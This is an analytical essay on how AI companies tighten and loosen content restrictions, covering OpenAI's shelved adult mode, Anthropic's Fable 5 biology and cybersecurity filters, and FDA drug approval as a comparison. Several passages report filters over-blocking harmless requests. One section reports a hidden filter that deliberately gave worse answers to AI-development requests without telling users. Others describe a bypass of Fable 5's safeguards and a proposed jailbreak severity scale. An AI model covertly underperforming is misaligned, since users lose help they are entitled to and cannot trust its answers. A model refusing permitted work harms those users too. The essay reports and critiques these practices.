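OpenAI's age predictor uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active to estimate whether the user is under 18. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) puts its error rate in internal tests at about 10%. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeats a Wall Street Journal figure that covers only one kind of error: at one point the system classified about 12% of minors as adults.

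Suppose a million people use ChatGPT, 10% of them minors and the rest adults, and the predictor misclassifies 10% of each group.

| Users | Treated as adults | Treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 810,000 | 90,000 |

If adult mode were open to everyone the predictor classified as an adult, 10,000 minors could use it, about one in 80 of the people with access. Half of the 180,000 people classified as minors would be adults. If 20% of the million were minors instead, 20,000 minors would have access.

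An overall error rate of 10% is of little use without this breakdown. A predictor that called everyone an adult would also be wrong about 10% of the million, and it would let in all 100,000 minors. The Journal's figure is more informative. The Journal also reported that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate among minors would give 12 million of them access. Many would never ask for erotica, and those who wanted it could find it elsewhere, which would limit the harm, but OpenAI would still find the number very hard to defend in court.

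OpenAI had ways to reduce it, such as a stricter cut-off score, which would let in fewer minors but treat more adults as minors. Those adults can appeal, unlike the programmer whose exploit request a classifier blocks. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the selfie check they can take through Persona, an identity-verification company. Some adults resent having to hand over personal details because the software misclassified them, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported, but they do get their access back.

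OpenAI could also have opened adult mode only to people who had passed such a check, which is what "verified adults" in Altman's post seemed to mean. A minor whom the predictor mistook for an adult would then still have to pass the check. In the example, if we guess that one minor in ten would try to get in and that the check would wrongly pass 10% of those, 1,000 would succeed instead of 10,000. A selfie may yield only another estimate of age, but Persona can also ask for a government ID and compare its photo with the user's face, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* (autumn 2026). The predictor's error rate is therefore good evidence against relying on prediction to open adult mode, but much weaker evidence against opening it at all.

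### Blame, evidence and priorities

The problems with the model itself are harder to attribute to blame. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them write it reliably. When trained on data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web. The Journal reported a similar struggle to allow erotica while blocking non-consensual scenes and child sexual abuse material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

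This is evidence that a launch in early 2026 would have done some harm. It also shows how a restriction can become hard to remove even when nobody fears blame, because a company can't simply delete a refusal it has trained into its models. Better filters might solve the problem later. OpenAI had already limited the planned mode to text, which would have avoided the worst of what happened at xAI, where people used the Grok chatbot to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

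The advisers based their warnings partly on evidence and partly on conjecture. In January, OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, whose eight researchers and experts unanimously opposed the plan. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and minors to get access to the erotica. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". Such deaths are a good reason to worry about attachment to chatbots, but they don't show that erotica would make attachment more common or more dangerous.

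OpenAI cited the lack of hard data on these effects when it shelved the mode, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Researchers would have many people to study, since about one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). The warnings alone did not stop the plan, because OpenAI told the council that it would go ahead anyway.

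Employees raised further risks, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme material. Some also asked what erotica had to do with OpenAI's mission of making AI that benefits humanity. A person who reportedly left over the plan told the Financial Times that AI shouldn't replace friends or family, as quoted in heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*. That objection is about what the company should make, and an accurate age check would not have changed it.

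The objection closest to the blame argument came from investors, some of whom asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In terms of the earlier inequalities, they thought the company's share of the benefit was too small to outweigh the expected blame. They only needed to believe that people would hold OpenAI responsible if something went wrong, not that adult mode would hurt anyone. By then OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over deaths, and that same week it had listed those lawsuits among the top risks to its business in a document for investors. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

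But OpenAI was also dropping products unrelated to erotica. It closed its video app, Sora, in the same week, and Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) interprets the retreat from adult content as part of a turn towards business customers, who pay more reliably. On that reading, OpenAI may have shelved adult mode simply because its engineers could make the company more money by working on something else.

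### The image rules of March 2025

About seven months before Altman's post, OpenAI replaced blanket bans on images with narrower rules, and that change did reach users. Joanne Jang's post about it gave examples. ChatGPT could now depict public figures, who could ask OpenAI to exclude them, and could show a swastika in an educational or cultural setting. It would also no longer refuse to make someone in a picture look heavier, because refusing implied that being heavy was offensive in itself. OpenAI kept tighter limits where younger people were concerned.

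OpenAI does not appear to have publicly reversed this change. The safeguards it has since added to the image generator may still block some images that the March 2025 rules allowed. To find out, someone would have to send the same requests to each version.

The image rules were easier to launch than adult mode for several reasons. They didn't depend on knowing the user's age, and Jang explained them after the product was out, whereas Altman promised adult mode before the safeguards existed. The new rules also helped with many everyday requests. And OpenAI adopted them before the Raine lawsuit, when it could expect less blame. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered, but they show that OpenAI can loosen a sensitive restriction when it has a narrower rule ready to replace it.

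### Did the safeguards fail, or did OpenAI give up on them?

In January 2026, OpenAI considered its age predictor good enough to impose extra protections on users who seemed young. Two months later, the predictor's errors were among the reported reasons OpenAI did not lift any restrictions for adults. This is consistent with a ratchet, in which OpenAI demands less of a safeguard when it tightens a rule than when it loosens one.

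There is a good reason for the double standard, however. When the predictor is used to add protections, a minor it mistakes for an adult is no worse off than before, and an adult it mistakes for a minor can appeal. But using it to unlock erotica gives every minor it mistakes for an adult access to material that was previously blocked. Even a company that didn't fear blame would want the predictor to be more accurate before using it that way.

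The timing fits less well with the view that the restriction survived only because the safeguards failed. OpenAI had heard its council's objections in January and was working on age prediction throughout, yet in early March it still said that adult mode was coming. By the end of the month it had abandoned the timetable. In between, the Journal had published the "sexy suicide coach" remark and OpenAI had begun to cut side projects, neither of which made the filters or the age predictor any worse.

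Failed safeguards probably explain why adult mode missed its first two launch dates. The small expected revenue and OpenAI's fear for its reputation better explain why it then put development on hold instead of improving the filters and asking users for ID. These two reasons are hard to separate, because OpenAI would have had more reason to accept blame for a more profitable feature.

### No exit criterion

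OpenAI repeatedly named conditions for allowing erotica, but never one that outsiders could check. In October 2025, the condition was age-gating. In December, it was better age prediction. Simo said the company was testing how well the system identified teenagers without misidentifying adults, but she gave no target. OpenAI's announcement of the January rollout gave no accuracy figure either, and the company later told the Journal only that its predictor met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

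In March 2026, the condition became "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments". OpenAI named no study or deadline, and no result that would lead it to lift the restriction. When AFP asked for comment, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add". An exit criterion would specify such a result. For example, it could require that fewer than one minor in 1,000 get past the age check, and that adults who use the mode for six months be no lonelier than similar adults who don't.

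Waiting for research can be sensible when data is missing, but ChatGPT's restriction makes this research harder to do. OpenAI needs to study adults who have explicit conversations with a chatbot, and it can't observe many of them on ChatGPT while it blocks such conversations there. It would have to run a small trial with verified adults or study users of rival services. It may do neither, since it had also discussed scrapping the project entirely, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

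## Claude Fable 5: biology and cybersecurity filters tightened, then narrowed

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic tightened and loosened the filters on its model Claude Fable 5. The loosening reached users, unlike ChatGPT's adult mode. Anthropic publicly explained most of the changes, but nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which chose what to measure and publish.

### The launch filters

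In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend important software. On June 9, Anthropic launched a successor in two versions that share the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, to the same group and sold Fable 5, with strong filters, to the public.

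Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. A flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That average does not reflect the experience of biologists, who must have met the filter constantly. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. On Fable 5, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, partly because it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and partly because Fable 5 was better at real laboratory science. In one test, Fable 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used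 in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than at any earlier launch. In early July, Anthropic published the categories its classifiers were meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
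| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Blocked |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Blocked a large fraction, as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allowed, apart from false positives |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do these things. The programmer with the old server wants an exploit, so his request falls in the second row, even though the flaw is already public. His request goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own cybersecurity filters.

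Anthropic could have waited for more precise filters, but according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that would have meant weeks or months of delay for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. Competition may therefore have made these filters stricter, by rewarding an early release that only broad filters could justify. At launch, Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and promised to narrow them.

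### The filter that users couldn't see

Fable 5 had another filter, on requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic feared speeding up AI development as a whole but was unsure how serious that risk was, according to the system card passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. When this filter flagged a request, Fable 5 gave a deliberately worse answer without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

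Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the backlash began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the practice "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the filter visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as in biology and cybersecurity.

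*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's technical reason for the secrecy. People can probe a filter they can see, so a visible filter has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible filter can be targeted more narrowly and so produce very few false positives. When Anthropic ended the secrecy, it warned that users might see more false positives.

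The visible filter is still better for keeping restrictions reversible. If users get a deliberately weak answer without a notice, they can't tell a false positive from an ordinary failure of the model. Users then have nothing specific to complain about, and the company gets little evidence that its filter is too broad.

The blame argument assumes that people seldom blame a company for restricting. Here people blamed Anthropic immediately, but much of their anger was about the secrecy. Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred it to drop this kind of refusal entirely. Anthropic did narrow the filter's stated target. According to Silicon Canals, the company said the filter covered data pipelines for the largest language models and low-level code for certain unusual chips, and presented it as a way to keep foreign adversaries from catching up.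 Anthropic didn't mention this filter when it announced looser filters in August and September.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

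Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating an attack that used one of them. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models.

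Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the new classifier prevented almost no harm, because an attacker could get the same result from any of eight other models. In the earlier inequality, p·H was close to zero for these requests, so even a small loss to the programmers whose harmless requests the classifier flagged would outweigh the benefit.

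Anthropic's situation was different because its newest models were off the market, and refusing to change anything might have kept them there. A company in that position would accept many false positives, whatever it thought of the danger. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the government demanded the classifier or Anthropic offered it.

The government's initial caution is easier to defend. It acted when the models were three days old, and Anthropic and its partners spent the following two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic's comparison also has limits. The company had a strong commercial interest in finding the bypass harmless, and it compared only what the Amazon researchers had obtained. Someone else might have obtained more with the same bypass, though Anthropic thinks not, because it believes the bypass reached only into the safety margin. The Center for AI Standards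 and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that the center considered both sets extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, there was less reason to add to them.

The export controls were fully reversed after 18 days, but the classifier that Anthropic built in response stayed in place, along with its false positives. Counting only government orders would therefore miss the lasting restriction.

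### A scale for bypasses

The dispute in June was hard to settle partly because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass, usually called a "jailbreak". Anthropic began drafting a rating method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the draft's publication on July 4.

The draft scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

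- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 without further assessment, however easy or well known it is. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would presumably have scored 0 or close to it.

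Assessors compare a bypass with the tools available at the time, so the same bypass can become less serious as tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Tying restrictions to such a scale would create a reason to loosen them as other tools improved. But the draft lets assessors raise the final level above the calculated score if they think the score understates the danger, and doesn't let them lower it if they think the score exaggerates the danger. This protects against a company playing down an embarrassing bypass. The scale also would not have bound the government in June, since it is a proposal by companies for their own use and for discussions with officials.

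### Rewriting the biology rules

Anthropic spent several weeks on the first loosening, which it announced on August 7. The biology classifier learns what to block from what Anthropic calls a constitution, a set of written rules that separate permitted from restricted content. Anthropic rewrote those rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier on them, and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful requests and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through.

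In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85% across its products. People who asked about a lab result or a symptom could usually get an answer from Fable 5 itself.

Total fallbacks fell by less, because requests about other subjects still triggered their own filters. The size of the drop also varied by product. For example, if biology caused 40% of fallbacks in a general chatbot and 5% in a coding tool, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the chatbot's total by 34% and the coding tool's by about 4%.

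In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the result more narrowly, applying the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Patients and students therefore gained a great deal from the change, but a virologist may have gained nothing, since Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By then the other model was the newer Opus 5, so being redirected was probably less of a drawback for the virologist than in June.

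Complaints probably hastened the change. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the over-blocking as a running joke and mentioned users whose sessions had stopped mid-task. Joseph Perla, the founder of an AI routing company, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). False positives are usually hard to see, but Fable 5 notified users of each fallback, which made it easier for them to complain publicly and gave Anthropic a commercial reason to act.

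### Vulnerability finding becomes permitted

On September 1, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 as its top public model and loosened the cybersecurity filters. It said in one place that the filters block "60% fewer false positives", and in another that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These claims aren't equivalent, because interventions also include requests that the filters were right to block.

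Anthropic had also changed the rule so that Fable 5.1 may look for software flaws, which Fable 5 often refused to do. Some of the 60% therefore came from permitting what the filters had blocked on purpose, and some from making fewer mistakes. Anthropic did not say how much came from each.

It is also uncertain whether the September filters were looser than those at launch, because the June classifier had tightened them in between. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards", presumably the ones in force since July. A 60% fall leaves 40% of the interventions, so Fable 5.1 would intervene less often than Fable 5 did on June 9 unless the June classifier had multiplied interventions by 2.5 or more. That seems unlikely, but Anthropic never published the size of the increase.

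Anthropic loosened this rule while its models were getting better at hacking. It rated Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with more permissive filters, as the strongest cybersecurity model it had released. Fear of blame alone should have led to a stricter rule for a more dangerous model. In July, Anthropic had reasoned that finding and reporting flaws helps defenders more than attackers, at least when other models could find the same flaws.

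The programmer can now ask Fable 5.1 to search the server's source code for other flaws, but he still can't use it to write his exploit. Anthropic continues to redirect requests to write exploits, carry out penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) or search compiled programs for flaws.

Comparing the two versions of the model gives a rough idea of how much the remaining filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The underlying model is the same, so most of the gap probably comes from tasks on which the filters intervened. The loss is noticeable for a test of ordinary technical work, although risky requests may be less common among ordinary users than in the test.

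### Access for verified users

Anthropic's main answer for professionals is trusted access, which leaves the public filters in place and loosens them for people it has checked. The Cyber Verification Program originally gave security workers looser filters on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic extended it to Mythos 5.1 and divided it into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

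| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | None |

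All tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage, among other things. Individual applicants must show a government ID and may have to take a selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access need background checks, strict login security and evidence of their work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

The restriction on exploits has hardly changed for someone in the programmer's position. He could get Defense Access within days, which might be enough to confirm that the server is vulnerable. But to have the model write the exploit, he would need Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals. To qualify, a small testing firm without better-known credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two testers with recognised certificates. If the server belongs to a client, he would also need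 separate approval to use the program for client work.

Trusted access also gives Anthropic wide discretion. It can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page adds that Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers the legal environment where an applicant operates. These precautions may be sensible, but applicants can't know in advance how Anthropic will apply them.

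The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. It gives researchers Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research, while the other filters stay on. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants, by invitation only, by September. By November, researchers could apply.

Some defenders can also benefit from the model without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code, would run on Mythos 5. The customer gets a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't ask the model for anything else. An attacker has much less to gain from this product than from direct access, so Anthropic can offer it more widely.

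Fable 5.2, released on November 9, doesn't seem to have changed the public filters much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the same arrangement, in which many cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5. Alongside the release, Anthropic loosened restrictions for verified users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both verification programs as recently expanded.

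### The missing false negatives

Anthropic reported in both its August post and its September announcement how much less often the filters interrupt harmless requests, but not how many more harmful requests get through. The company wrote of the retrained biology classifier only that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an 85% fall came from a better classifier or a looser setting. In the earlier example of 10,000 people asking for exploits, moving the same classifier from the stricter setting to the looser one cuts false positives by two thirds, but raises the number of harmful requests that get through from three to ten. A better classifier could achieve the same cut and still miss only three.

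Anthropic says its classifier got better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible, because Anthropic used more detailed rules and new training examples, which should improve accuracy. But Anthropic's diagram of the change also shows the boundary moving, so that Fable 5 answers requests that used to fall within the safety margin. Answering them should add some risk, though perhaps very little.

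Anthropic commissioned tests of the cybersecurity filters from two outside organisations, along with automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan, and reported no sign of a critical bypass. Critical is the top level of its severity scale, so less serious bypasses may exist. The tests also concern attempts to trick the filters, whereas a false negative can be a plainly worded harmful request that the classifier misjudges.

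Anthropic published a number for the benefit of each change but only a general assurance about the drawback. When it tightened the cybersecurity filters in June, it reported that the new classifier caught over 99% of bypass attempts, but not how much false positives had increased. For the loosened biology filters, it published the fall in false positives but not the change in false negatives. Publishing both the false-positive and false-negative rates for every change would let outsiders judge whether a filter had become more accurate or only more permissive, and an overall miss rate would be of little help to an attacker trying to get past it.

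### Does this count as reversing a restriction?

A sceptic could say that Anthropic reversed nothing, because it said at launch that the filters were broader than it wanted and then narrowed them towards what it had intended. Even after the August change, Fable 5 blocked more biology than Anthropic's earlier models, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons.

The comparison with earlier models is not quite fair, because they were less capable. A model that outperforms experts may give a dangerous answer to a question about modifying a virus, even if an earlier model's harmless answer would have added nothing to a textbook. Users also lost no help when Fable 5 launched, because they could keep using the Opus models. Even with broad filters, Fable 5 gave people more help than they would have had if Anthropic had held it back until the filters were precise.

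The sceptic is right that planned narrowing is easier than reversing a settled policy. Nobody at Anthropic had to admit that the launch filters were a mistake, and because the company had promised the change in advance, blame would be shared if something went wrong. But the ratchet hypothesis predicts that companies will break such promises. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter 59 days after the launch, even though every reason for caution in June still applied in August and the government had shown that it could take the model off the market over a single report.

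The clearest reversal was Anthropic's decision to permit searches for software flaws. In July, it had said it meant to block the discovery of flaws that other models miss. In September, it announced that Fable 5.1 could identify flaws and, apart from limits on compiled programs, made no exception for those that other models miss. Anthropic had changed what it wanted to block, two months after tightening restrictions in the same field under government pressure.

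The case does fit a weaker ratchet, in which restrictions tighten faster than they loosen. Anthropic took 18 days to add a classifier in June and another nine weeks to loosen the cybersecurity filters. But the difference could have other causes than blame. The June classifier was easy to test because it had one known target, whereas loosening a filter safely means checking many kinds of harmful request that the new version might miss. Anthropic was also under pressure to act quickly in June, when its newest models were off the market, and had no similar pressure in July or August.

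Anthropic came closer to setting an exit criterion for exploits and penetration testing than OpenAI did for erotica. It wrote in July that it expected to block such work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". In October it opened Red Team Access, which meets that condition for organisations that qualify. It set no comparable condition for giving the general public exploits or help with virology. In its August post, it offered biologists trusted access but gave no date or test result that would end the block for everyone.

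## Drug approval: blame for harm against blame for delay

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. If it approves a harmful drug, reporters can identify the victims and interview their families. Some patients also die when it holds back a good drug, but nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that these patients lie in an "invisible graveyard", the phrase that Joanne Jang found too morbid for AI. FEE campaigns for free markets, and Tabarrok thinks the FDA is far too cautious. Economists and political scientists have been testing that claim for half a century.

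### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Around 1960, a sedative called thalidomide caused severe deformities in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Nearly all of them were in Europe, because the FDA had not approved the drug. Congress had already held long hearings on drug prices, advertising and the weak evidence that many medicines worked, but had not passed a law. After the news from Europe, it passed the Drug Amendments of 1962 unanimously.

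The 1962 law required companies to show that a drug worked. This was its main new requirement, and it had little to do with thalidomide, which had been kept off the US market by a 1938 rule that companies also had to show a drug was safe. The law also changed what happened when the FDA did nothing. Previously, a new drug could go on sale automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the agency objected. Now the company had to wait for approval, so an official with doubts could avoid blame by putting off a decision.

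In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effects of the amendments. Companies had introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to a sympathetic summary in Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that drugs introduced after the amendments were at least as likely to be ineffective as earlier ones. He put the net cost of the amendments at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

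*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) responded to Peltzman's estimate in the journal that had published it. The estimate does have weak points. The number of new drugs could have fallen because researchers had already made the easy discoveries, though that wouldn't explain why American companies increasingly launched their drugs abroad before trying the American market. Peltzman also inferred how useful drugs were from what doctors prescribed and patients bought. If doctors and patients could judge drugs that well, there was little need for the law.

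Rare disasters are even harder to include. Suppose that without the amendments, a drug disaster costing $10 billion would happen once every 30 years. Preventing these disasters would be worth about $333 million a year, as much as Peltzman's entire net cost, but eight years of data would probably not include one.

Peltzman had estimated the deaths caused by delay, but officials did not rush to relax the rules. According to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, the policy community's reception of such studies was "exceedingly chilly". An estimate of statistical deaths evidently influenced the FDA much less than the photographs from Europe had influenced Congress.

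### AIDS and blame for delay

In the 1980s, people with AIDS expected to die within a few years and knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and accused the agency of killing them by delaying those drugs. The people harmed by delay could now be identified, and they could speak to reporters before they died. In terms of the earlier inequalities, the agency could now be blamed for keeping a restriction too. Few people whom a chatbot refuses have similar advantages, since they often don't know what they are missing and have never met the others it refuses.

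Some statistical evidence suggests that such pressure works. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of what sways the agency. In one, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter examined drug reviews from 1977 to 2000 and found that the FDA moved faster when a disease had wealthier patient groups and more media coverage. Carpenter argues that publicity makes delay more politically damaging, and gives AIDS as an example. But heavily covered diseases may also be deadlier or harder to treat, which would be good medical reasons to hurry. The research is also thin, and two research programs produced more than half of the 15 studies.

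Two changes then loosened drug approval in 1992. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must later confirm that patients benefit. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay for additional reviewers and the FDA commits to deadlines. In 1997, Congress shortened the deadline for ordinary applications to 10 months and kept it at six for urgent ones, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001 (KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*).

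Researchers disagree about why reviews got faster. According to Forrest and colleagues, Carpenter's team found that every 100 additional staff cut review times by 3.3 months, and that the FDA could have achieved nearly all the improvement by reallocating its existing budget. Mary Olson, an economist, found that the fee system cut review times by 34% even after accounting for the added resources. If Carpenter's team is right, much of the delay that critics blamed on excessive caution came from a backlog. A restriction can outlast its usefulness because nobody has time to review it, and in that case hiring reviewers is a better remedy than changing whom the public blames.

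### Whether faster review made drugs less safe

Carpenter and two colleagues at Harvard used approvals from 1950 to 2004 to test whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe. After 1992, approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, such as a withdrawal or a severe new warning, than drugs it took longer to review.

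The drugs approved just before the deadline did worse than those that missed it, which were presumably at least as difficult to review. So the result probably can't be explained by the FDA approving the easy drugs early and leaving the difficult ones until the deadline approached. The FDA replied with its own count, which showed somewhat more withdrawals among the deadline drugs but not enough to rule out chance. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the researchers rechecked their figures and stood by them. Their study is decent evidence that rushing a decision to meet a deadline does harm, but weaker evidence against fast review in general. The researchers thought the FDA could review drugs just as quickly with more staff and fewer deadlines.

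More safety problems can still be worth accepting if patients get good drugs sooner. The economists Philipson and Sun estimated that faster reviews under the user-fee acts were worth $18–31 billion to patients and companies, while the loss of safety cost at most $5.6–16.6 billion. The lowest benefit exceeds the highest cost by only $1.4 billion. A more recent analysis, *Peltzman Revisited*, similarly finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because it helped the wider economy as well as people's health.

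Evidence also suggests that accelerated approval is linked to more safety problems. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, cites earlier research that found this link, and its own analysis found it too. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, followed 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it can't show how much of this was due to faster approval.

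They do show that the FDA can loosen a rule provisionally. By 2025, 33 of the 52 drugs had moved to full approval for their original use, 11 had lost that use, and eight were still waiting for a decision.

### After Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx was one of the drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Congress responded in 2007 with the FDA Amendments Act, which gave the agency more power to require studies after approval. The act also let the FDA make companies manage a drug's risks, for instance by entering every patient in a central registry, according to Psychiatric Times.

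The rules tightened after an incident, as the ratchet hypothesis predicts. But Congress mostly added duties that apply once a drug is on sale, and it kept accelerated approval and the deadlines. Closer monitoring can make early approval easier to defend, because the FDA has a better chance of catching a mistake.

The agency has since made some lenient decisions. In 2016, it approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after strong pressure from patients and even though its outside advisers had voted against it. In 2021, it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, also against its advisers' recommendation.

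Forrest and colleagues describe two broader comparisons of the FDA with its advisers. In the first, which covered 2010 to 2015, 81% of disagreements were cases where the FDA turned down a product its advisers had supported. The second, which extended to 2021, found that the FDA approved drugs more often than its advisers recommended, particularly after negative votes. The studies cover overlapping years and somewhat different decisions, so they don't prove that the FDA has changed. But if the FDA feared only blame for harm, it would be unlikely to have approved drugs its advisers doubted.

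### How strict should a trial be?

None of this shows how cautious the FDA should be. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% probability that a useless drug will look effective in a trial by chance, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated which probability would harm patients least.

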